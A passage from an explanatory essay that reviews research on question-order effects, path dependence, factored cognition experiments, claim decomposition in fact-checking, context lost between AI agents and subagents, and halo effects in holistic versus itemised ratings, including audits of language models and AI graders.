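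A much simpler process can produce the same equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives a proof using plain repetition. Suppose that a share *a* of people would say yes to A if it came first, and a share *b* would say yes to B if it came first. On the second question, each person repeats their first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answers as though the question had come first. The probability of different answers is then

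(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds in either order. But order still affects the answers to each question. The share who say yes to B changes by r(a − b) when B comes second. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.4, support for B falls from 80% when it is asked first to 68% when it is asked second, while support for A rises from 50% to 62%. In both orders, 30% of people answer one question yes and the other no.

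Plain repetition can't fully explain order effects in people, though, because it always pulls the two approval rates towards each other by equal amounts and so can't produce additive or subtractive effects. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues tested a repetition model that predicted larger order effects for questions whose approval rates were further apart, but found almost no such relationship in the surveys (a correlation of 0.04).

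Other psychologists have proposed more flexible explanations based on ordinary probability. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* discusses models in which people sometimes repeat a choice. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, argue that people reason by ordinary probability with random errors, and that the first question can prime the answer to the second. Their model also predicts that certain other combinations of people's probability estimates will average zero, as they do in experiments. Costello and Watts say the quantum model cannot account for this.

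Repeated questions also pose a problem for the quantum model. We would normally expect people who answer A, then B, then A again to repeat their first answer to A. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) shows that standard quantum theory can't combine this stability with an order effect. Busemeyer, one of the co-authors, later worked with Wang to test whether people really are that stable, using 325 people and 12 sets of issues. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), they report results that favour the quantum prediction that answering B makes the second answer to A uncertain. The equality is well supported for paired survey questions, but it doesn't show which of these mechanisms causes it.

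### Earlier decisions that bind later ones

Order can also change the conclusion when every person's opinions stay fixed. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004), Christian List considers a group that decides connected propositions one at a time. If its earlier decisions logically settle the next proposition, the group accepts what follows from them. Otherwise it goes by its own view, for example by majority vote. The process is *path-dependent* if the outcome depends on the order.

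Suppose three councillors consider the town's bridge again.

| | The rust is spreading | If the rust is spreading, the bridge should close | The bridge should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majorities contradict each other even though each councillor is consistent, which is the discursive dilemma again. If the council votes on the propositions one by one, it never sees the contradiction, because the first two votes settle the third proposition. The outcome therefore depends on which proposition comes last.

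| Last proposition | The first two votes | What the council must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge should close | The rust is spreading; if so, the bridge should close | The bridge should close |
| If the rust is spreading, the bridge should close | The rust is spreading; the bridge should not close | Spreading rust is not enough reason to close it |
| The rust is spreading | If the rust is spreading, the bridge should close; the bridge should not close | The rust is not spreading |

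The council closes the bridge in only two of the six possible orders. In another two, it commits to a claim about rust that two of its three members reject, and a later decision about repairs might rely on that claim.

List proves that path dependence occurs if and only if the decision-maker's starting judgments violate certain conditions of rationality, as the council's majorities do here. A single person with consistent beliefs would reach the same conclusions in any order, as the engineer does with her two weather and delivery calculations. But a person or a language model with inconsistent beliefs can be path-dependent. List also shows that groups cannot avoid path dependence under some conditions, and that it lets whoever sets the order manipulate the result. For example, a councillor who wanted the bridge closed would put that vote last.

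### Question order in a language model

In a July 2026 audit, Kang applied the QQ equality to the small language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. For each pair, Kang measured the probability of each of the two possible answers to the first question, then inserted each answer into the conversation and measured the probabilities of the answers to the second question. Multiplying the probabilities gave the chance of each combination of answers. Kang then repeated the process with the questions in reverse order.

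Order often had a large effect. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the shifts in the two questions' answers added up to more than 30 percentage points, and in the other four they added up to less than 3. In one pair, asking a question second instead of first raised the probability of a "yes" by 99 points. Kang counted the QQ equality as satisfied if the probability of answering the two questions differently changed by no more than 2 points between the orders. Five of the 18 pairs met this standard.

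We can learn little from these verdicts about how the model arrives at its answers, because most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Kang calls a pair *saturated* if, at more than half of the points measured, the model gave one answer a probability above 99%. Of the 18 pairs, 17 were saturated. Telling the model to answer like a survey respondent didn't help much, since seven of the eight pairs tested that way were still saturated.

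In a human survey, a 60% approval rate usually reflects disagreement between people, and changing the order of the questions may change a few people's minds. A model that is nearly certain of its answer tends either to keep it or to reverse it completely. For one pair of questions, the model gave a 39% chance of "yes" to both and a 61% chance of "no" to both in one order, but answered "no" to both with near certainty in the other. The two answers matched in every case, so the pair satisfied the equality perfectly despite a large order effect.

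The results also depended on arbitrary answer labels. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to reply A or B, and swapping the meanings of the letters changed the verdict on the equality for four of those pairs. Kang therefore recommends checking for saturation and trying both sets of labels before treating a model's probabilities like survey results. The audit covered only one 4-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning mode switched off, so it can't show how common such order effects are in other models.

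### Forcing the first answer

Researchers can assign a language model's earlier answer, which survey researchers can't do with people. Armstrong (2026) did this in *Written Once, Read Differently*, using 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. The November preprint covers 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Each subject has six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Pairing the questions in both orders gives 30 pairs per subject, or 3,600 in total.

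For each pair, Armstrong placed the first question in a conversation and inserted "Yes" as the model's own answer. A second conversation was identical except that the answer was "No". Both then continued with the same second question. The *coupling* is the difference between the log-odds of a "yes" to that question:

κ = log-odds(yes to question 2, after "Yes") − log-odds(yes to question 2, after "No").

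The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the model answers yes to the second subquestion with probability 0.73 after "Yes" to the first and 0.50 after "No", the log-odds are about 1 and 0, so the coupling κ is about 1. The coupling is positive when a first answer of "Yes" makes a second "Yes" more likely than a first answer of "No" does, and negative when it makes it less likely.

This design removes the effect of reminders, because the same first question appears in both conversations. It also rules out new evidence as an explanation, because the inserted answer doesn't depend on the facts about chess. In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer shifted the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, the average was 71 points. The effect was still 6 points in the 70-billion-parameter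 Llama model and 12 in the largest Qwen model.

The shift was often away from the first answer. The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another. Negative coupling can be reasonable, because someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But the questions' meanings alone can't explain the lowest figures. Five of the six questions about social groups concern good qualities, such as honesty and competence, which most people would expect to go together. Pairs of these questions make up about 17% of all pairs, more than the share with positive coupling in two of the models.

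The model with 12% was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Kang had also tested. Armstrong's main prompt told the models to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey. When the prompt described a helpful assistant instead, the share of pairs with positive coupling in this model rose from 12% to 81%. An overseer can't assume that a model's later answers will tend to agree with its earlier ones, or that results from one prompt will hold for another.

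Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents each token with a long list of numbers. The difference between these numbers after "Yes" and after "No" gives a direction, as the difference between two points on a map does. Armstrong averaged this difference over many questions to get one direction for each model, then held the numbers constant along it across a range of the model's layers. This removed most of the coupling. Over all pairs, at most 15% of it remained in any model. When Armstrong grouped the pairs by how confident the model was in its second answer, at most 17% remained in any group. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75%.

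Most of the effect therefore depends on a single direction, but the models also use that direction for things other than consistency. Even with a version of the method that did little damage to the models' general ability, three of the 19 instruction-tuned models changed their answers to more than a fifth of questions posed on their own. Armstrong suggests that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, and doesn't recommend removing it in practice without further testing. The experiments used inserted answers, single-word replies and no reasoning, in models well behind the current frontier. They show that an earlier answer can influence a later one without being evidence for it, but it is unknown how large the effect is in a modern system that reasons before it answers.

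### Which designs are exposed to order effects?

If a different person or a fresh copy of a model answers each subquestion in an isolated context, earlier questions and answers can't influence the later answers. They can when a model works through a list of subquestions in a single conversation, or when an AI grader gives its verdicts on a whole rubric one after another. Isolation fails if the decomposer puts an earlier answer into a later question, as in "Given that the beams are rusting, is the bridge safe?"

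Order matters again when the decomposer reads each answer before writing the next subquestion, as H does in the method of Christiano and colleagues. H can ask only a fixed number of questions. Suppose a decomposer can ask three about the town's bridge. One who starts with the inspection learns about the rust, asks what repairs would cost and then asks who could pay for them. One who starts with ambulances learns about the six-minute delay, asks how many emergencies there are on the west bank and then asks whether an ambulance could be stationed there. Every answerer may be isolated, careful and correct, but because of where they started, the first decomposer never learns about the ambulance delay and the second never learns about the rust. An incorrect first answer could do further damage, because the decomposer would use it to choose the next question.

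Order can affect the recombination step if one person or model reads all the answers and forms an overall judgment. The reader may give more weight to an early answer, or interpret later ones in its light. A clerk who only counts votes avoids this problem. The survey results make such an effect plausible, but neither Kang nor Armstrong tested a model that combines answers written by others.

Keeping the answerers separate doesn't prevent path dependence. Even if the three councillors voted in different rooms, the order of the questions would still decide whether the bridge closed, as long as the council treated each result as settled. A system that keeps a growing list of accepted claims and rejects whatever contradicts them has the same problem. If it collected all the judgments before accepting any, the contradiction would be visible, but someone would still have to decide which judgment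 to give up.

An engineer who always starts with the structure, or a model that has learned to start with whatever reviewers find most natural, puts the same kind of consideration first every time. Choosing the order at random for each new question would remove the advantage that consideration gets from going first, though individual conclusions would still be less reliable.

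## What did factored cognition experiments find about lost context?

Isolated contexts stop earlier answers from influencing later ones, but they also hide information an answerer may need. In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which tested how well people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. Later work on fact-checking and teams of AI agents has measured similar losses in software.

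### Judging one step of an argument

Each trial began with a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One example was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, by building a *claim tree*. The claim is the root, several subclaims support it, and short quotations from the review support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, rebutted each step using only quotations from it.

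The judges did not see the review. Some saw the root claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Both groups also saw the rebuttals for their step.

Ought used three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added the subclaims, which gave an average of 4.2 steps per tree. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones.

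At least four people judged each step, and Ought checked whether a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a chosen threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%, so a step with those estimates would fail at a threshold of 50%. Ought accepted the root claim only if every step in the tree passed.

### How often did the judges get it right?

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest *recall* (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping *precision* (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 0.80. The results for depths 0 and 1 include two trees that were left out at depth 2 because they had too few judgments there.

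| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

People who saw only the claim did little better than guessing, so the judges at depths 1 and 2 must have learned something from the arguments. But rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 at depth 2, and the precision of 0.91 is based on only 11 accepted claims. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is also too small to show that subclaims helped, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read.

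Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, so the procedure probably looks better here than it would on new trees. Other settings gave quite different results at depth 2.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

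The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and most average estimates were above 50% even for false claims. Using the 1st percentile counteracts this leniency because it is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments on average, so one very sceptical judge could usually get the claim rejected. The rule rejected nearly all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

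### What the judges could not see

To study the mistakes, Ought used a separate setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false claims that the procedure accepted and 12 true ones that it rejected. (The precision and accuracy in the table imply eight accepted false claims, an inconsistency that Ought doesn't explain.)

In eight of the nine false positives, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence, much as the students with pruned fault trees overlooked missing causes. Eight of the nine also had steps that were too complex. In one tree, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics, its politically charged reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of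 history, and no subclaim specified which aspect of the film he was glad about. The second expert couldn't point this out, since no quotation from the review would show that a subclaim was missing.

Quotations can also mislead when the missing information is in the rest of the review. The claim in another tree was that a film features a group of high-school activists. One supporting quotation called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents", and another mentioned "slumming brats". Without more context, "kids" and "brats" could well mean teenagers. But the reviewer was describing immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college.

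Ought gives a general description of such cases. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The odds that the claim is true are more than 3 to 2 given the quotation alone, but less than 1 to 9 given the whole review. The rest of the review must therefore be more than 13 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. That is strong evidence, but it may be spread over 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for about 200. If the evidence consists of five independent hints of equal strength, quoting one in a rebuttal would lower a judge's probability only from 60% to about 47%, and quoting two would lower it only to about 35%.

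*The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, calls evidence of this kind an "undercutter", meaning evidence that supports a claim locally but is defeated by context, missing conditions or omitted counterevidence.

Lost context also led to wrong rejections. One review described a woman who faces a racist patient, a truck belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The whole paragraph gives a good impression of the film, but no single sentence does, and a few short quotations couldn't convey it. In six of the 12 false negatives, the evidence was similarly ambiguous or indirect.

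Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12. Some wrote vague claims or did not give clear enough evidence, and others added subclaims that were more specific than the argument needed. Under the weakest-link rule, one unnecessary subclaim that the review doesn't support is enough to get a true root claim rejected, even if every judge answers correctly.

### Was it the missing context or the tree?

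Every tree argued for its root claim, so the 25 trees for false claims were slanted by design, although their quotations were genuine. At the setting used for the error analysis, judges accepted nine of the 25, which shows that accurate quotations can lead isolated judges to a false conclusion. The results don't show how much of the error came from the way the tree presented the case and how much from hiding the rest of the review.

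Ought did not have different experts build trees for the same claim. To separate the effect of the tree from the effect of missing context, researchers would need at least two trees per claim and two groups of judges for each tree, one that sees a single step and one that also has the whole review. Suppose isolated judges accepted a false claim 70% of the time with one tree and 40% with the other, while judges with the review accepted it 25% of the time with either. The choice of tree would then matter only when context was missing. If the 30-point gap remained when judges had the review, the choice of tree would have an effect of its own. No published experiment seems to have used this design.

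Ought also warns that the people who built the trees were its own employees, knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions to choose claims that depth-2 trees would support best. Untrained experts might also be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, and the resulting weak trees would then explain some of the judges' success. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, so they were not fully isolated, though Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had affected them.

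Ought lists no later experiment of this kind with human judges among its factored cognition work. The two later items it lists are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine calls to language models.

### Passing on notes and summaries

Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an earlier project in which 103 volunteer programmers tried 40 mathematical programming puzzles between September and November 2018. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers solved four puzzles in 48 hours of total work.

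These programmers could see everything, but they often lacked the time to take it in. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten-minute turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when someone had already identified a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people made substantial progress, but a one-line bug remained at the end. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the code, which was hard to do in one turn.

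These results provide little evidence of how inefficient relay work is, because forty-eight hours amounts to about seven turns per puzzle on average, the players had no practice at dividing up such work, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare them with people working alone. The results do show how much later players depended on how earlier players described the remaining task. In a related study, mentioned in the discussion of the relay post, people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suggested that it discouraged experimentation too early.

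In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model based on GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries until only one remained. People could check each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. The team split the books mainly by length, so nobody was choosing subquestions to suit a conclusion. A detail could still disappear if it seemed unimportant in its own passage and mattered only at the end of the book.

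### Claims cut up for fact-checking

Automated fact-checkers often use a language model to split a text into subclaims, check each against evidence and combine the verdicts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example of a sentence that says France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One method turns part of this into "France has population of 64.5 million". A checker that sees only this subclaim could find a higher figure that includes the overseas departments and wrongly reject the subclaim.

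Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a similar problem with a claim about someone's view of government regulations. If the split omits which regulations the person meant, a fact-checker may find that the person took the opposite view on AI or healthcare regulations. Because people may notice the missing detail only after the fact-check, Metropolitansky and Larson propose measuring whether restoring the context changes the verdict, instead of asking people whether a claim looks complete.

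Different splits can give the same text very different scores. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates several ways to split the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If the score is the share of subclaims that are true, the splits score as follows:

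| Subclaims about Babbage | True | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was a food critic; he was French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The first list leaves out most of the sentence, and the third joins each true statement to a false one. The facts and the scoring rule stay the same, so this example passes the test for an effect of the split. Wanner and colleagues also applied several splitting methods to biographies that 12 language models had each written about 500 people, and found that the factuality scores of the same biographies changed with the method. The average number of subclaims that the original sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography.

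Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared three splitting methods with no splitting. The table shows the results for claims taken from Wikipedia, measured by balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

| Splitting method | Average number of subclaims | Weaker checker (AlignScore) | Stronger checker (MiniCheck) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1.0 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
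| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| WiCE | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

Two of the three methods helped the weaker checker slightly, but all three hurt the stronger one. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off: shorter claims are easier to check, but splitting adds errors, and a checker that can already handle the whole claim benefits less. Each method also had its own typical errors. FActScore tended to divide claims too finely, while VeriScore tended to leave out context. In splitting a text about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter jet, VeriScore omitted the passage about what the jet's success would depend on. FActScore included it, but one of its subclaims was "One factor is its performance in combat situations", and an isolated checker can't determine from this what the performance is a factor in.

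More recent models have not removed the problem. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of splitting short, difficult claims with each of two Qwen3.5 models. Both models got their best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, when they checked the whole claim. The larger model scored 86.2 without splitting and between 81.1 and 85.9 with it, and the smaller model scored 87.6 without splitting and between 81.5 and 83.5 with it. The test favoured checking whole claims because the evidence was supplied with each claim. If the models had to search for evidence, narrower subclaims might help them find better evidence.

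Liu and colleagues traced most of their own method's gap to wrongly rejected claims, since one refuted part could get the whole claim rejected. Hu and colleagues used a less strict rule, the harmonic mean of the parts' scores, but it too gives great weight to the lowest score. If two parts score 0.9 and a third scores 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.25, well below their pass mark of 0.5. Under rules like these, finer splits make rejection more likely, as they did with the multi-step arguments earlier.

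Lost context causes only some of the damage. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that yes-or-no subquestions made the model worse at checking numerical claims, mainly because some of them drew it towards side issues. The effect of splitting also depends on the evidence given to each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score by 0.06 on one dataset when each subclaim had its own matching evidence. When every subclaim was given the same evidence for the whole claim, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered the score by 0.07 on another.

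Splitting a claim can also correct a mistake that comes from judging it as a whole. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a three-part medical claim in which the evidence supported two parts and contradicted the third, about the direction of a change in certain neurons. When a model checked the whole claim, the two correct parts could outweigh the wrong one. Checking the parts separately led to the right verdict, but only with a rule that rejects a claim if any part is false. The paper also describes its rule as a majority vote, which would have accepted the claim two to one.

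Some splitting systems lose very little context. For *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11, mostly minor. Two had an unresolved reference, such as a pronoun, and none omitted anything. Correcting the 11 flawed splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 averaged over all 120.

These fact-checking studies come closer than Ought's experiment to comparing decomposers, because they apply several splitting methods to the same text. But the methods differ in how finely and completely they split, and none was designed to favour a particular verdict. In the study by Hu and colleagues, each subclaim was also a search query, so a new split could bring in new evidence. The studies show that the choice of decomposer affects the result, but they don't separate the effect of framing from the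 effect of lost context.

### Work divided among AI agents

Many AI systems now have a main agent that hands parts of a job to subagents. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that subagents do not see the main agent's context, so the main agent has to repeat whatever they need to know. The main agent sees only their final output. Information can therefore be lost in the main agent's instructions or in the subagents' summaries.

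He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates both kinds of loss. For a job with N findings and k levels of agents, He's model puts the number that reach the final answer at

Y = Cᵏ μᵏ⁻¹ N¹⁻ᵟ.

Here C is the probability that a single finding survives one summary, which He puts at 0.571. The probability that an agent understands its instructions, μ, is 0.939, so agents misunderstand about one set of instructions in 16. The exponent δ, about 0.34, describes how findings get lost as there are more of them to attend to. With 100 findings, a single agent would keep about 12 and a two-level team about 6.

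The estimate for instructions comes from 1,012 records of real multi-agent systems, though He notes that most of the evidence for this part of the model comes from one system. The estimate for summaries is less direct, because He counted a search result as surviving if the research agent's next message mentioned it. An agent that ignores an irrelevant result hasn't lost anything useful, and it can still return to the result later. The halving is therefore a prediction of the model, not a measurement of what two-level teams forget. He also argues that extra levels help by exposing the main agent to fewer errors.

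In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower loss directly. They asked language models to build software agents for simulated business customers. In the standard set-up, one agent talked to the customer and planned the work, while a coding subagent saw only the planner's written instructions. The finished software had to use particular field names to read and return data. When it didn't, the researchers checked the records to see whether the planner had never learned the field name, had learned it but not passed it on, or had passed it on to a subagent that still made a mistake.

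The planner knew the name but did not pass it on in 29 of 292 builds, or about 10%. All 29 were in tasks where the software had to read attached files, and 24 were in one task, reviewing documents for policy violations. On that task, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. The true count may be higher than 29, because when a name arrived after the subagent had written the code, Srivastava and colleagues counted it as the subagent's mistake.

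The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, passed on the field name in all 18 of their builds with attachments. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each failed to pass it on in four of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B in eight. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their developers' own coding tools, none of the software they built failed to read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the specification as a file, so that it no longer depends on the planner to pass on these details.

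A missing field name is relatively easy to detect because the software fails when someone tests it with an attachment. If a planner leaves out a reason to doubt its own plan, the subagent may still produce work that runs and looks complete. The check that Srivastava and colleagues used would miss that omission because it searches only for exact field names.

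## When does decomposition remove a bias instead of passing it on?

Hiding context from an answerer can also improve the answer, because some context is misleading. A good first impression of a job candidate, or a remark by whoever asked the question, can influence every judgment that follows. Judging each part separately may prevent this, for both people and models. The evidence comes from job interviews, ratings, numerical estimates and an early experiment with a language model.

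### One impression, many ratings

In the *halo effect*, an overall impression of something, or one striking feature of it, influences how people rate its other features. An interviewer who likes a candidate's confident manner may also rate the candidate highly for punctuality without any evidence of it.

Suppose the town is choosing a firm to repair its bridge, and rates each bidder from 0 to 10 on price, safety record, design, schedule and staff. One firm gives a polished presentation that leads anyone who sees it to add an undeserved point to every rating they give. If one councillor rates all five items, the firm's average is 1 point too high. The ratings are also consistent, so they look like five separate reasons to hire the firm, although they partly reflect one reaction to the presentation. If five councillors each rate one item, and only one of them sees the presentation, the average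 is 0.2 points too high. Separating the judgments removes four fifths of the bias without improving anyone's judgment.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, write that people form such impressions quickly, often on little evidence, and change them slowly. They add that an impression can also slant an interviewer's questions, much as the assigned hypothesis did in Snyder and Swann's study. Fixing the questions in advance prevents the impression from slanting them.

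### Structured interviews

In the Israeli Army in 1956, Kahneman noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their performance poorly. He replaced these ratings with separate scores on six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought and "masculine pride". The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall ratings had. The interviewers' intuition was also useful if they waited until they had scored the traits, and combining it with the scores gave the best predictions.

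Research on hiring provides similar evidence. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) revises estimates of how well different selection methods predict job performance. Earlier estimates had not properly corrected for the fact that employers usually see only how the people they hired perform. The revision lowered the estimated correlation between unstructured interviews and performance by 0.19, and structured interviews had the highest average correlation of any method.

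In a structured interview, though, interviewers also ask every candidate about the same things and use the same rating scales, so these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from separate scores. Whoever writes the list of traits can still pass on a bias. Even if "masculine pride" had nothing to do with being a good soldier, it would have made up a sixth of each recruit's average, however carefully the interviewers scored it.

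### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman and his co-authors adapted the structured interview to business decisions such as buying a company. Their Mediating Assessments Protocol has three rules.

1. Before evaluating the options, the decision-makers choose a handful of assessments that matter for the decision, such as the quality of the other company's managers.
2. People rate each one on the facts, without being influenced by each other or by the other ratings.
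3. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the ratings are complete, unless someone discovers a fatal problem such as accounting fraud.

When a board is deciding on a purchase, each chapter of the report it receives ends with a rating of how strongly the chapter's evidence supports or opposes the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. The board discusses the ratings one at a time, then looks at them together and votes. Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the ratings fixed weights because they want to leave room for informed intuition. A general impression can therefore still influence the vote, but by then every board member can see the ratings that conflict with it.

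The first rule, to fix the list of topics in advance, guards against a bias that develops while people work on a decision. As enthusiasm for a deal grows, the topics under discussion tend to change, and a serious concern may end up in an appendix. A fixed list keeps that concern in view, but the rule can't correct a list that was slanted from the start. Kahneman and colleagues describe a venture capital firm whose criteria reflected its own investment philosophy, and say another investor might have chosen different ones.

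There is little direct evidence that the protocol works. Members of the venture capital firm said it saved them time and improved several investment decisions, but people often speak well of a procedure they have chosen. Kahneman and his co-authors wrote that its quantitative effects would "take years to assess".

### Holistic and itemised ratings

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to switch to itemised ratings for research proposals, on the grounds that nobody had compared them with overall ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) made that comparison at scientific conventions. Some people gave each talk a single overall rating, while others rated it on five criteria. In four of the six sessions, those who used the five criteria agreed with one another more,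 and three of these differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment, with posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

Better agreement doesn't necessarily mean less bias, since raters who share a bias can agree with each other. Averaging five ratings also cancels some random error, even if a halo effect biases all five. The study is therefore better evidence that itemising ratings reduces noise than that it reduces bias.

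Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, asked people to rate colleges and job applicants, either as a whole or one characteristic at a time. In the two college experiments, the combined itemised ratings followed the listed characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. This is to be expected, because people who gave itemised ratings rated only those characteristics. People also compared the colleges in pairs, which provides a better test. The itemised ratings matched these comparisons better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60.

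Itemised ratings generally separated the most relevant characteristics from the least relevant more sharply than overall ratings did, but participants in all three experiments preferred to give overall ratings. The experiment with job applicants tested whether people prefer overall ratings because these let them use criteria that appeal to them but shouldn't count. An itemised rating can exclude an improper criterion, such as an applicant's looks, only if the person who writes the list leaves it out.

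AI graders may show a halo effect too, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives this as the reason for scoring one criterion at a time. The effect is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so an essay's ratings should agree to some extent even without it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the halo effect from this expected agreement in the scores that 12 AI graders gave to essays. In its main analysis, the AI graders showed more halo than one group of human raters and about as much as another. The result reversed under a different calibration. On one set of essays, the typical AI grader then had a halo score of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. Because the scores depend so much on calibration, it isn't clear whether AI graders show more halo than people do.

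### Estimating a quantity by parts

Splitting a question can also help people estimate a number they don't know. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students up to five such problems. One was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The others estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with cameras, the share of those with Polaroid cameras, the packs used per owner and the share of film that was colour. Simple arithmetic then gave the total.

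The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an estimate that is half or twice the true value has an error factor of 2. Splitting the question reduced the median error factor in 11 of 13 comparisons, left it the same in one and increased it slightly in one. For the amount of tobacco grown in the United States, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates built from subquestions. The people who wrote the subquestions did not know the true answers when they wrote them, so they could not steer the estimates towards those answers. In a small extra test, 11 students who made their own splits did worse on both problems than 11 who were given ready-made splits, but the differences were not significant.

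Later experiments found narrower benefits. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected splitting to help mainly with very large, uncertain numbers, because people have little intuition for them and may guess too low. They tested this on ten quantities with 280 people. The table shows the average error factors.

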